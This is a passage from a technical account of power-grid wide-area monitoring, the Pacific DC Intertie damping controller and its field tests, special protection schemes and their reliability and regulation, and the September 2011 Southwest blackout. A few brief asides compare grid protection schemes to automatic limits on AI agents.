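With a measurement window of six cycles, or 0.1 seconds, a 0.4 Hz swing between regions keeps 99.7 per cent of its amplitude in the measurements. An oscillation at 4 Hz keeps 76 per cent, one at 8 Hz keeps 23 per cent, and one at 10 Hz disappears. This loss matters more now because power electronics in solar plants, wind farms and data centres can produce faster oscillations than traditional generators do. Researchers have reported one at 14.7 Hz from a data centre.

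A flattened oscillation may still be detectable. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?*, point out that the window shrinks the background noise at the same frequency by the same factor. A narrow-band detector therefore loses little, whereas a broadband one compares the shrunken oscillation with noise at other frequencies that the window barely reduces. In their simulations, a detector covering 1 to 15 Hz caught an 8 Hz oscillation less than 20 per cent of the time, while a narrow-band one caught it almost every time. The argument fails at 10 Hz, where nothing is left to detect, and it doesn't cover noise that enters after the averaging. The measured size will also be too small, so an operator could detect a fast oscillation but underestimate its size.

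A stream sampled at 60 phasors per second also cannot represent an oscillation faster than 30 Hz, and different disturbances can look identical in it. Xu and Xu note that waveform components at 15, 45 and 75 Hz would all appear as a 15 Hz oscillation.

Wrong time stamps can be more dangerous than missing data because the readings still look plausible. In the two-region example, a one-millisecond clock error would change the angle from 23.6 degrees to either 2 or 45 degrees. PMUs normally flag a lost satellite signal, but the software that receives their data has to check for the flag and respond. Bad or unsuitable data can also spoil an analysis after the event. NERC's first estimate of damping at the end of the 2019 oscillation was wrong because a second generator, far from Florida, kept oscillating for about ten seconds after the first had shut down.

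Tampering with the data would be a particular risk for controls that act on it without a person's approval. In *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) simulated false measurements in such a system and found that better detectors reduced the possible harm but never eliminated it.

### How much acts automatically

Most of these systems still produce only a display, an alarm or an email. CIGRE's study found a limited number of practical examples of control and special protection based on synchrophasors, and Rajapakse says they are not widespread. He also considers the technology not yet reliable enough for several critical uses, including protection and real-time detection of fast instability.

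South Australia has one of the examples. Its scheme estimates how much power the region has suddenly lost by adding the change in flow from neighbouring states to the power that the region's own rotors give up as they slow down. This second part is

Δ*P* = 2*E* × *r*/*f*₀,

where *E* is the energy stored in the rotors, *r* is how fast the frequency is falling and *f*₀ is the normal frequency, 50 Hz. If the rotors hold 6,000 megawatt-seconds and the frequency is falling by 1 Hz per second, they are supplying 240 MW. The scheme also uses the angle between South Australia and the rest of the eastern Australian grid as a measure of stress. For a moderate event it calls on large batteries, and for a severe one it also disconnects customers. Its designers tested it with recordings of real events and with simulations connected to the actual controller.

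In Britain, a pilot project used similar measurements to estimate the size and location of a sudden power shortage and to order a response from batteries, wind farms and customers in less than a second. Both systems respond to a disturbance. The Pacific DC Intertie controller had the harder task of adjusting power continuously, so each action affected its next measurement.

### The first intertie control

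The Pacific DC Intertie runs alongside the alternating-current lines between the Northwest and California. Its converters can change the power it carries almost instantly, so it is well suited to opposing north-south swings. When the northern generators run slightly fast, the link can carry more power south, which slows them down and speeds up the southern ones. Half a swing later, when the northern generators run slightly slow, it can carry less.

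BPA's engineers first tried this in the 1970s because swings at about 0.3 Hz were dying away very slowly. They designed and tested a control in 1975, and Trudnowski dates the installation of a prototype to 1978. It used a local measurement, the power flow on the parallel alternating-current lines. The control damped the swing it was built for but destabilised a faster one, in which British Columbia swings against the rest of the grid. The engineers eventually switched it off.

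*PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to a "zero", a frequency at which changes in the link's power hardly affect the measured flow. The timing of the measurement relative to the control differs above and below that frequency, so a control tuned to counter slow swings can amplify faster ones. Turning the control up then increases damping of the slow swings but reduces damping of the faster ones. Automatic limits on groups of AI agents could have a similar flaw if designers tested them only on the behaviour they wanted to suppress.

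### Feedback from two places

Sandia National Laboratories, BPA and Montana Technological University began work on a new controller in 2013. Instead of the nearby power flow, it used the difference in frequency between two places:

Δ*P* = *K* × (*f*_north − *f*_south).

Here Δ*P* is the power that the controller adds to the link's scheduled southward flow, and *K* is the gain, in megawatts per millihertz (a thousandth of a hertz). The northern measurement normally came from the John Day substation, near the link's northern end in Oregon, and the southern one from Malin, where the lines cross into California. If the frequency at John Day is 5 millihertz higher than at Malin and the gain is 10, the controller sends an extra 50 MW south.

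This acts like a shock absorber. Let δ be the deviation of the angle between north and south from its normal value. A single swing without the controller follows

δ″ + 2ζωδ′ + ω²δ = 0,

where each prime marks a rate of change and ω is again 2π times the swing's frequency. The difference in frequency is proportional to δ′, so the controller adds a term *c*δ′, with *c* proportional to the gain. The damping ratio becomes

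ζ + *c*/(2ω),

and the term that sets the swing's frequency stays the same.

When the whole grid loses power, both frequencies fall together, so the difference between them changes little and the controller does almost nothing. It therefore does not interfere with the governors and control-room software that restore frequency.

In earlier simulations, measuring at the southern end of the link, near Los Angeles, had worked better. The team chose Malin, although it was less effective, to stay within BPA's territory.

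### Delays, gain and the supervisor

The controller damps a swing only if its changes in power arrive at the right point in the swing's cycle. For a swing at f hertz, a delay of τ seconds multiplies the added damping by roughly cos(2π*f*τ). At 0.4 Hz, a delay of 0.1 seconds removes about 3 per cent of the added damping, 0.625 seconds removes all of it, and a longer delay makes the swing grow. After BPA rebuilt the northern converter station in 2015, the link responded in an average of 13 milliseconds, which left most of the allowable delay for measurement and communication.

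Delay matters more at higher frequencies, which limited the gain. Schoenwald and colleagues estimated that at a gain of about 28 MW per millihertz, the controller would make the link itself oscillate at around 4 Hz, much faster than any swing between regions. They set the highest prudent gain at half that, or 14 MW per millihertz, and recommended 9 to 12.

The controller calculated 12 versions of the frequency difference at once, using four PMUs in the north and three in the south. If it lost its preferred pair, it switched smoothly to the next available one. Some of the backups, which used the Big Eddy substation in the north, had to run at half the gain to stay safely stable, so they gave less damping.

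A supervisory program could disable the controller if it detected a problem. *Open-Loop Testing Results for the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2017) lists its checks, which include repeated data, loss of the satellite signal, poor time quality, excessive delay, angles or frequencies outside their expected range, and unequal delays between the two measurements. If the whole grid's frequency were falling by 50 millihertz per second and the southern reading were 0.1 seconds older than the northern one, the controller would calculate a difference of 5 millihertz where none exists. At a gain of 10 MW per millihertz, it would then change the link's power by 50 MW.

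Repeated data deserves its own check because a frozen frequency can look perfectly normal, as the stalled charts in FirstEnergy's control room did.

### What the tests found

The team tested the controller on the real grid in 2016, 2017 and 2018. In the most informative tests, BPA switched on the resistor at Chief Joseph, which absorbed 1,400 MW for half a second and set the grid swinging. The engineers did this once with the controller on and once with it off, a few minutes apart, and estimated the damping ratio of the main north-south mode:

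| Test | Gain (MW per millihertz) | Controller off | Controller on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9 | 11.7% | 16.1% | +4.4 |
| September 2016 | 12 | 12.7% | 17.8% | +5.1 |
| May 2017 | 9 | 13.1% | 14.4% | +1.3 |
| May 2017 | 12 | 13.3% | 16.1% | +2.8 |
| May 2018 | 9 | 9.8% | 15.8% | +6.0 |
| May 2018 | 15 | 10.2% | 16.1% | +5.9 |

Damping improved every time, which is good evidence that the controller worked, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In theory, a higher gain should add more damping, but the largest increase came at the lowest gain. Schoenwald and colleagues attribute this to noise and to the grid's already high damping, which makes swings die out too quickly to measure precisely.

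The team also looked for the side effect that had ended the first control. The British Columbia mode became slightly smaller, and a mode centred on Montana did not change. For the slower north-south mode, centred on Alberta, damping seemed slightly worse in two tests, better in one and unchanged in two. The engineers concluded that the controller had little or no effect on this mode and that other changes on the grid probably explained the differences. That is plausible because the link has little influence over Alberta, but five tests are too few to rule out a small harmful effect. These results therefore don't fully support what they claim in their summary, that the supervisor ensures damping never gets worse.

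The controller also reduced forced oscillations that the team injected through the link at 0.4 and 1 Hz. It slightly amplified those at 3 and 5 Hz, where the link's response is less steady. These faster oscillations hardly spread beyond their source.

The last test was to run the controller unattended. BPA cancelled a first attempt in June 2017 to allow more time for simulations. From 24 May to 21 June 2018 the controller ran day and night, with its output limited to 25 MW instead of 125 MW. It responded correctly to several real disturbances, including faults on the link itself, and the team found no harmful side effects. The low limit made the trial safer but kept the improvement in damping small.

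### Would it have helped in 1996?

After automatic generation control had raised output on 10 August 1996, the recorded damping ratio was about −2.7 per cent. Adding the 1.3 to 6 percentage points from the tests would give between −1.4 and +3.3 per cent, so the swings would have died away in the better cases. But every test was run on a grid with damping of about 10 per cent or more, and nobody knows whether the same gain would have added as much damping to a badly weakened grid. The link's converters also kept reaching their limits that day.

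The limit on the controller's output is another reason for caution. At a gain of 10, it reaches 125 MW when the two frequencies differ by 12.5 millihertz. It cannot exceed that output for larger swings, so for a swing ten times that size, its effective gain would be about an eighth of the normal value. The controller would have had to stop the oscillation while it was still small, because it would have been far too weak by the time the California-Oregon lines were swinging by 1,600 MW. Trudnowski, who helped to develop it, says that wide-area controls provide extra margin but have a limited effect.

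### Present status

In August 2026, Trudnowski described the controller as a prototype that is "currently not operating". Sandia had called it the first successful demonstration in North America of real-time feedback control using PMUs on an actual grid. The team had hoped the unattended test would build confidence for permanent use.

Trudnowski does not explain why the controller is out of use, but his history of the western grid suggests that it is needed less than before. Since about 2015, solar power in southern California has greatly changed the flows on the California-Oregon lines, and damping problems have eased. A permanent controller would still need maintenance, working communication links and someone responsible for its errors. BPA may reasonably have judged that the benefit was too small for a grid that is usually well damped, though damping could worsen if the flows change again.

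## Special protection schemes: design, record and rules

Unlike the Pacific DC Intertie controller, which made small, continuous adjustments, special protection schemes usually take one large, planned step, often within a fraction of a second of losing a line. Utilities often build them because they are quicker to build and cheaper than new lines, according to NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013), and sometimes because a new line can't get a permit. A scheme lets the existing grid carry more power, but the grid then depends on the scheme working.

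### From arming to action

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2), the North American standard for these schemes, gives the example of a power station that feeds a city over two lines, neither of which can carry its full output alone. If the station has three 300 MW generators and each line can carry 500 MW, N-1 security would normally limit the station to 500 MW, because either line might trip. A scheme would allow it to produce the full 900 MW.

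The scheme is armed, or ready to act, only when the two lines together carry more than 500 MW. Below that level one line can carry everything, so disconnecting a generator would do only harm. Relays at the ends of the lines detect that a breaker has opened. A controller then looks up the flow just before the trip in a table and sends trip signals to the generators:

| Flow before the trip | Generators disconnected | Flow on the remaining line |
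|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 MW | None | Up to 500 MW |
| 500 to 750 MW | One | 333 to 500 MW |
| 750 to 900 MW | Two | 250 to 300 MW |

Engineers prepare such tables by simulating each line loss at many levels of flow. The scheme is fast because it doesn't have to simulate anything during the emergency, but the quality of its action depends on how accurate the model behind those simulations was. The table also goes out of date when the grid changes. For example, if a new customer connects partway along one of the lines, the scheme has to monitor three line sections instead of two, and its logic has to change.

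### Dropping generators to keep two regions in step

In the Pacific Northwest, the Bonneville Power Administration's scheme disconnects hydroelectric generators when major lines to California trip. Its main purpose is to keep the two regions' grids synchronized, so it has much less time to act than a scheme that responds to overloads.

In the earlier example, two identical lines join two regions, and each line can carry at most 2,500 MW. Suppose the north is sending 3,000 MW south, at an angle of 36.9 degrees, when one line trips. The northern turbines still produce a surplus of 3,000 MW, but the remaining line cannot carry that much at any angle, so the northern generators speed up and fall out of step with the south. If the scheme drops 1,000 MW of northern generation, the surplus shrinks to 2,000 MW, which the line can carry at 53.1 degrees.

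The generators must not gain too much speed before the scheme acts. Immediately after the trip, the line carries only 1,500 MW, and the rest of the surplus accelerates the northern rotors. They have to lose the extra speed before the angle reaches 126.9 degrees, because beyond that point the line carries less than 2,000 MW and they speed up again. If δ₀ is the starting angle, δ₁ the angle when the scheme acts and δ₂ the point of no return, the regions stay in step if

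3,000(δ₁ − δ₀) + 2,000(δ₂ − δ₁) < ∫ 2,500 sin δ dδ,

with the integral taken from δ₀ to δ₂ and all angles in radians. The left side represents the energy that the surplus puts in and the right side the energy that the line carries away. The integral comes to 3,500, so the angle may grow by at most 0.358 radians, or 20.5 degrees, before the scheme acts.

The angle accelerates at

δ″ = (π*f*₀/*E*) × (surplus − flow on the line),

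where *f*₀ is 60 Hz and *E* is the energy stored in the northern rotors. If *E* is 75,000 megawatt-seconds, the angle grows by 20.5 degrees in a little under half a second. This simple model treats the southern region as too large to change speed and ignores the inertia of the generators that trip. Even so, it shows why no operator could do the job. The scheme also has a cost, because the whole interconnection is now 1,000 MW short and governors elsewhere have to make up the difference.

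### Events and measurements as triggers

Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues (2025), in *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics*, distinguish event-based schemes, which respond to a definite event such as a breaker trip, from response-based schemes, which respond to a measured quantity such as frequency or voltage. An event is the better trigger for dropping generators in half a second, because a breaker's position is known almost at once, whereas voltage and frequency take time to change.

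An event-based scheme covers only the events on its list. A region with 40 major lines has 40 possible single outages and 780 possible pairs, and the right response to each may depend on the flows and on which other lines are already out. A response-based scheme can handle causes that nobody foresaw, but it may react to a disturbance that would have passed on its own. Some designs combine the two. Vaiman, Hines and colleagues (2013) describe an Italian scheme that calculates how much load to disconnect based on which line tripped, which lines were already out and which lines have exceeded their limits.

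Malmer and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the five Nordic transmission operators, two Swedish regional grid companies and two industry firms. Most of the transmission operators were comfortable with local, event-based schemes but wary of wide-area schemes that act on synchrophasors. The exception was Iceland's operator, Landsnet, which had used synchrophasors to control equipment for about ten years and reported great improvements. Malmer and colleagues add that synchrophasor-based schemes can be simpler, because they measure the grid's response directly and so need less logic spread across substations. This argument is reasonable but rests mostly on opinion, and one of the firms that favoured wider use, Hitachi Energy, supplies grid equipment.

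### Central control

As the number of schemes grows, two of them may rely on the same generator. Suppose two schemes must each cut 300 MW of generation when a different line trips, and both are set to disconnect the same generator. Each works when tested alone, but if both lines trip, the second scheme has nothing left to disconnect.

Southern California Edison built many separate schemes and later created a centralised system to run them together. Relays in substations report outages and flows to central controllers, which choose what to disconnect and send the commands back. Engineers can check the logic of different schemes against each other and change it in one place. But a fault in the central software or the communication network could disable many schemes at once, so such a system needs much better protection against its own failures than a single local scheme does.

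### Failing to act and acting wrongly

Engineers reduce both kinds of error by giving a scheme several channels, each with its own sensors and logic. Let *p* be the chance that one channel fails to act when it should. If the channels fail independently, a scheme that acts when at least two of three channels agree will fail to act with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The same formula gives the chance of a false action if *p* is replaced by *q*, the chance that one channel calls for action during a disturbance that doesn't require it. With both set at 1 per cent, the common arrangements compare as follows:

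| Arrangement | Failure to act | False action |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can act | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, engineers can improve dependability only by reducing security, and vice versa. Two-out-of-three voting makes failures to operate and false operations each about 34 times less likely than with a single channel.

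The calculation is wrong if the channels share a fault. Suppose one-tenth of each channel's failures to act come from a cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause contributes 0.1 per cent and the independent failures only about 0.024 per cent, for a total roughly four times the figure in the table. Adding more identical channels cannot bring the total below 0.1 per cent. The Florida turbine's voting failed because of a shared fault in 2019.

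Software is a common source of shared faults because identical channels run the same code. EPRI, in work for nuclear power plants, notes that good development processes can't guarantee perfect results and that software generally can't be proven free of defects. Engineers therefore sometimes use different software or equipment in each channel. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has studied how much such diversity a nuclear plant needs. Diversity doesn't help, however, if every channel uses the same wrong table of actions.

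Voting also cannot help if the generator's breaker sticks. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, list other ways to survive a single failure, including overarming, or preparing to disconnect more generation than necessary. In the three-generator example, a flow of 600 MW requires the scheme to drop one 200 MW unit. If it is set to drop two, one stuck breaker does no harm. But when both breakers work, the grid loses an extra 200 MW, so engineers must check that it can spare them.

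Malmer and colleagues report a view, found in the literature and held by the consultancy DNV, that a failure to act is generally worse than a false action. That is probably true of a single failure and a single false action, but there are far more opportunities for false actions. If a scheme is needed once in ten years and goes through 50 other disturbances a year, it has 500 chances to act wrongly for every chance to fail to act. If the two error rates are equal, dependability should come first only if a failure to act does more than 500 times as much harm as a false action. Arming reduces the number of chances to act wrongly, because a scheme that is switched off during most of the 50 disturbances cannot act in them.

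### How many schemes there are and how well they work

Henneberg and Erwin count 552 schemes in North America, 282 of them in the West and 117 in the Northeast. The western figure dates from April 2016 and the others from 2011, when the West had 192. Madani, Novosel and colleagues write in *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes (SIPS)* that grids with long lines and distant power stations are more prone to voltage collapse and loss of synchronism than densely connected ones, which helps to explain the western total. Among the Nordic operators, Norway's Statnett has hundreds of schemes and Finland's Fingrid almost none. The Nordic and American counts aren't comparable, because the Nordic survey includes under-frequency load shedding and NERC leaves it out.

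*Industry experience with special protection schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996) reports the best-known reliability survey, which covered more than 100 schemes worldwide. IEEE, the engineers' association, and CIGRE jointly asked designers and operators how well their schemes had performed and what reliability criteria they had used. *IEEE PSRC Report on Global Industry Experiences With System Integrity Protection Schemes* (Madani, Novosel and colleagues, 2010) summarises a successor survey, which asked about operating experience, voting and testing. Such surveys depend on what owners notice and choose to report, and owners may easily overlook a hidden fault in a scheme that has never had to act.

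The record of a single scheme is also too short to prove much about its reliability. If a scheme has worked all 20 times it was needed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a scheme with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of working 20 times in a row ((1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Combining the records of many schemes gives a larger sample, but NERC describes each scheme as a unique, customised assembly of equipment, so a good average is weak evidence that any particular scheme is reliable.

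In the blackouts of 1996 and 2003, one scheme was out of service when it was needed, another did too little and a third responded to a line failure that had not happened. In September 2011, schemes in Arizona and Southern California worsened a cascade. These cases show how schemes can fail but not how often, since investigators study blackouts much more closely than they study the times a scheme prevents one.

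### Two successes

On 8 January 2021, the continental European grid split in two. According to ENTSO-E's investigation, the split began when a protective relay opened an overloaded connection inside the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia. Power shifted to other lines, which tripped in turn, and within about 45 seconds the south-east had separated from the rest. The north-west lost the roughly 6,300 MW it had been importing from the south-east, and its frequency fell to 49.74 Hz. Automatic equipment disconnected about 1,700 MW of load belonging to large industrial customers in France and Italy, whose contracts allowed grid operators to cut their supply in such an emergency. The frequency soon steadied, and operators reconnected the two parts about an hour later.

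The contracts sensibly limited the power cuts to customers who had agreed to them and been paid. They are less likely to have saved Europe from a blackout. Frequency had fallen by 0.26 Hz. If the contracted customers covered 1,700 of the missing 6,300 MW before the low point, then without them the fall might have been about 0.36 Hz, to 49.64 Hz. This rough estimate is still far above the 49 Hz at which general load shedding begins.

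Automatic action came closer to being decisive in Great Britain in 2008. Vaiman and colleagues recount that two large generators tripped within two minutes of each other, a bigger loss than the grid was prepared for, and that the grid then lost more generation. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency at 48.795 Hz, and customers had power again within 20 to 40 minutes. The relays shed only 1.5 per cent of demand instead of the planned 6.5 per cent. Frequency had barely crossed the 48.8 Hz threshold for the first step, so small errors probably kept many relays from operating. The reduced shedding was enough that day, but it hardly shows that the scheme would have delivered its full amount in a larger emergency.

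### The North American rules

For years, North America had no enforceable standard for reviewing these schemes. In 2007 FERC declined to approve three proposed standards because they left regional organisations to write procedures that NERC had not submitted. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved PRC-012-2 to replace those three standards and gave the industry about three years to prepare.

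An owner must now submit each new or significantly changed scheme to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner can put the scheme into service only after resolving every problem the coordinator finds. NERC gave this job to reliability coordinators because they have the widest view of the grid and are less likely than other parties to have a stake in the scheme. Retiring a scheme also requires a review.

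At least once every five years, the planning coordinator, which studies the future grid in its area, must evaluate each scheme again:

- The scheme must still deal with the condition it was built for.
- It must not interact harmfully with other schemes or with protection and control equipment.
- If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event.
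- If a faulty component triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must stay stable, without cascading and within its voltage limits and equipment ratings.

The last two tests don't apply to "limited impact" schemes, which must be unable to cause or contribute to a cascade or instability, whether they fail to act or act by mistake. The standard initially gave this status to older western schemes that the region had classed as local. The region had based that class only on the effects of a failure to act, not on the harm a mistaken action could do. Vaiman and colleagues put 62 per cent of western schemes in the local class. The five-yearly evaluation covers both errors, so the first round should have checked the older schemes for harm from mistaken action.

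When a scheme acts, or fails to act when expected, its owner normally has 120 days to analyse what happened. If there is a deficiency, the owner has six months to prepare a plan to correct it. Owners must also test each scheme's functions at least every six years, or every twelve for those with limited impact.

Those intervals are long for a hidden fault. If one arises at random about once in 50 years and only testing reveals it, a single-channel scheme will be defective about 6 per cent of the time if tested every six years, and 11 per cent if tested every twelve. Self-monitoring catches many faults sooner, and a correct operation counts as a test of the components involved. NERC acknowledges that some regions had been testing every year or two, and describes the longer intervals as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk of undiscovered faults.

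The rule on interactions is hard to satisfy because the West's 282 schemes form 39,621 possible pairs. In most pairs the schemes are too far apart to matter, but engineers need to know which pairs do matter, and these change as the grid changes. The standard tests for the failure of a single component, so a scheme can pass and still be vulnerable to a design error that affects all its channels.

Frequent changes to settings add another risk. Statnett's staff change the settings of their schemes about 2,000 times a year, mostly by arming and disarming them by hand. If they made one mistake in a thousand changes, the grid would have a wrongly set scheme about twice a year. Statnett wants to automate the work, while other Nordic operators would rather limit the number of schemes. Some old schemes are hard to remove because staff may hesitate to discard an undocumented scheme that could still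 be important.

### Whether protection invites heavier loading

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman raise a more basic objection to judging protection by the failures it prevents. In their computer model of a grid, demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. The grid settles at a load heavy enough to cause blackouts of all sizes. A measure that prevents small blackouts also removes some of the pressure to strengthen the grid. Loading can then rise, and in some of their simulations large blackouts became more frequent. They compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets fuel build up for a large one.

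Such a trade would be very hard to detect. Suppose a grid has ten blackouts of 100 MW every year and one of 60,000 MW every 50 years. The small blackouts total 1,000 MW a year, and the large ones average 1,200 MW a year. A scheme that halved the number of small blackouts would cut the total by 500 MW a year. If large blackouts then came every 35 years instead of every 50, they would add 514 MW a year and cancel the benefit. Operators would clearly see the improvement within a few years, but they would need centuries of records to confirm the harm.

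One objection is that the model represents planning too crudely, because real operators must respect N-1 security and so loading doesn't simply rise until blackouts push it back. This is a good objection to the model's exact results, but special protection schemes weaken it because they can raise the loading that N-1 security allows. In the example at the start of this section, the scheme raised the limit from 500 to 900 MW. According to FERC's order, NERC and a group of grid operators said planners assume all such schemes operate correctly when they test the grid against the main planning standard. Extra loading is therefore often the purpose of a scheme.

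Madani and colleagues, however, say the schemes are meant primarily to make the grid more secure, though they can also raise transfer limits. In practice, Statnett uses its schemes largely to increase capacity, and Sweden's operator is adding schemes to connect more wind farms. Fingrid has asked internally whether European rules allow operators to use schemes for capacity as well as reliability.

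Calvo, Tindemans and Strbac, in *Incorporating failures of System Protection Schemes into power system operation*, accept that the schemes can expose the grid to large failures and propose weighing that risk against the value of the extra capacity. For the three-generator station, suppose the additional 400 MW is worth $20 per megawatt-hour for 4,000 hours a year, or $32 million. If a line trips twice a year while the scheme is armed, and the scheme fails with probability *p* at an average cost of *C*, the scheme is worthwhile when

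2*pC* < $32 million.

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the scheme pays as long as a failure costs less than $1.6 billion. At 14 per cent, which 20 operations without a failure cannot rule out, the limit drops to about $115 million. This comparison is the right basis for the decision, but the result depends heavily on the failure rate, which operators rarely know. Few of the Nordic respondents carried out a probabilistic risk assessment before adding a scheme, and only Denmark's Energinet said it did a cost-benefit analysis. The owner of the power station may also receive most of the $32 million while the public bears most of the cost of a blackout.

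Evidence from blackouts supports part of the objection. Imai, Novosel and colleagues note that blackouts often occur in stressed grids with little margin, and *Review of defence plans in Europe* links a higher risk of wide-area blackouts to a worldwide trend of operating grids closer to their limits. But both sources attribute the heavier stress mainly to electricity markets and renewable generation, not to better protection. Imai and colleagues also recommend more automated schemes as part of the remedy.

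The objection is strongest for schemes that operators rely on when they set transfer limits. It is much weaker for what western engineers call safety nets, which respond to events beyond the normal planning rules. These made up 7 per cent of western schemes in the count by Vaiman and colleagues. A safety net can also fail to act or act when it shouldn't, but if nobody has raised the limits because of it, its failure to act leaves the grid no worse off than it was without one. Companies that add automatic cut-offs to AI agents would likewise have to choose whether to keep their existing limits or relax them because of the cut-offs.

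## Arizona and Southern California, September 2011: protection schemes that had not been studied together

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, an 11-minute cascade cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico. It began with the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line. A grid that met the N-1 rule would have survived that loss, but FERC and NERC investigators found that the grid did not meet the rule that day and that its operators did not know this. They also found that two automatic schemes had helped to spread the failure to San Diego, and that nobody had studied how those schemes would act together.

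### Three parallel routes into San Diego

Power from the east and north reached San Diego by three routes. The southern route was a chain of 500-kilovolt lines from Arizona, including the Hassayampa-North Gila line of Arizona Public Service (APS). The northern route, Path 44, had five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route, between these two, was made up of smaller lines belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District (Imperial), a utility in the Californian desert, and the federal Western Area Power Administration (WAPA). Because these lines ran parallel to the large ones, they carried some of the power bound for San Diego.

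That afternoon an APS technician was isolating a capacitor bank at North Gila. He wrote the completion time of step 6 on the line for step 8, then continued from step 9, skipping the step that diverts current around the equipment. The switch he opened drew an arc, which grew until it caused a short circuit. Relays correctly tripped the line in 43 milliseconds.

The line had been carrying 1,391 MW. About 77 per cent of this moved to Path 44, and the rest, about 320 MW, moved to the smaller lines in between. The same line had tripped in July without starting a cascade. In September, demand was close to its summer peak, but plant owners had already begun to shut down generation for maintenance, including more than 600 MW in Mexico.

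NERC's *Pacific Southwest Disturbance September 8, 2011* (2012) follows the cascade through the total current on Path 44, which is also what the San Onofre scheme measured:

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa-North Gila trips | 5,900 amperes |
| 15:28:16 | Imperial's two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | Imperial's Ramon transformer trips | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
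| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers in and near Yuma, Arizona, trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line feeding southern Imperial trips | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens the line between San Diego's grid and Imperial | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts Path 44 | 0 |

### Relays set close to normal ratings

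Each Coachella Valley transformer had a normal rating of 150 MVA and an emergency rating of 165 MVA. Imperial had set the relays to trip at about 191 MVA, or 127 per cent of the normal rating. When the APS line tripped, the load on each transformer jumped from 125 to 195 MVA. The relays tripped faster at larger overloads, and they disconnected both transformers within 39 seconds. Imperial planned to respond to such a loss by starting gas turbines, the fastest of which needed about ten minutes.

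NERC's relay loadability rule would have called for a setting of at least 150 per cent, or 225 MVA. With that setting, the relays would not have started timing at 195 MVA. However, the transformers' lower-voltage side was at 92 kilovolts, and the industry generally counted only equipment above 100 kilovolts as part of the bulk grid. Imperial had chosen cautious settings to protect the transformers, which were expensive and hard to replace, but these settings left operators no time to reduce the load on them.

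The Ramon transformer stayed in service four minutes longer because Imperial had mistakenly set its relay at 207 per cent of the normal rating instead of the intended 120 per cent. After the blackout Imperial corrected the setting to 120 per cent, which the investigators said increased the risk of another cascade.

When Ramon tripped, voltage collapsed in northern Imperial and automatic equipment disconnected 444 MW of load. Five minutes later a zone 3 relay, the type that had spread the 2003 cascade, tripped a line in the south. Imperial's remaining customers could now draw power only through San Diego's grid, over the 230-kilovolt S Line.

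### A scheme that moved the overload

Imperial and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) had a remedial action scheme on the S Line to protect a transformer at El Centro, in Imperial's territory. If more than 269 MW flowed north into Imperial, the scheme tripped generators in Mexico that fed the line. Above 289 MW, the scheme opened the line.

On 8 September it did both, four seconds apart. The generators had been producing 432 MW, some of which was helping to supply San Diego. Replacing that power over Path 44 at 230 kilovolts takes

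432,000 ÷ (√3 × 230) ≈ 1,080 amperes,

which agrees well with the recorded rise from 8,400 to 9,500. The scheme had relieved one line by adding load to another that was already in more danger. An automatic cut-off for one group of AI agents could similarly shift work to a second group and set off a cut-off there.

The El Centro transformer was loaded to 38 per cent of its normal rating, and its own relay would not have tripped below 178 per cent, so it did not need the scheme's protection. Imperial had added another transformer at El Centro since the scheme was introduced, and changes elsewhere had dealt with the scheme's other original purpose, so the investigators questioned whether the scheme was still necessary. Imperial had supplied the settings without studying how they would interact with its other protection, and SDG&E had checked them only against its own protection.

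The investigators simulated what would have happened if the scheme had acted differently:

| Action on the S Line | Current on Path 44 | San Onofre scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Trip the generators, then open the line (actual) | 8,700 amperes | Operates |
| Open the line only | About 7,730 | Probably does not operate |
| Trip the generators only | Above 8,000 | Operates |
| Do nothing | Above 8,000 | Operates |

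Removing the scheme altogether would therefore not have prevented the blackout in San Diego. Opening the line helped San Diego by cutting off Imperial's demand, but tripping the generators more than cancelled this benefit.

### The San Onofre separation scheme

Southern California Edison, which owned most of the nuclear plant, also owned a protection scheme in the plant's switchyard. The scheme added up the current on the five lines of Path 44 and started a timer when the total exceeded 8,000 amperes, or roughly 3,100 MW. The delay before it acted became shorter as the overload grew, down to a fixed minimum. On 8 September the scheme acted about 26 seconds after the current crossed the threshold. It disconnected all five lines from the plant and from Edison's grid to the north, which cut San Diego, Baja California and Yuma off from the rest of the Western Interconnection.

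The scheme had never operated before. Edison classed it as a safety net and believed this meant it did not have to study the scheme's effects. SDG&E, which stood to lose its supply, had not studied the scheme either. Edison also did not submit the scheme to WECC's review committee. At the time, WECC's definition of remedial action schemes excluded safety nets, although NERC's definition covered them. WECC changed its definition three weeks after the blackout, and the later standard PRC-012-2 requires a review of such schemes.

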